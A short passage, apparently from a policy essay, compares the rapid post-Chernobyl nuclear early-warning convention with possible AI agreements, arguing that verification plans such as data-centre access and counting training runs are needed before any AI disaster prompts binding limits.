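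After a crisis, governments tend to adopt whatever plan is ready. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires early warning of nuclear accidents. They moved this quickly partly because the IAEA had already drawn up guidelines on the subject. Governments that want an AI agreement after a disaster would similarly have to work out beforehand who may enter a data centre and how to count a training run.

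These proposals might also need a disaster to persuade governments to accept binding limits. The attack on Hugging Face drew questions from Brussels and helped prompt company leaders to call for restraint, but it has not led to a binding limit anywhere. An accident large enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing could do damage that no later agreement would repair, or each government could blame the other and race harder.
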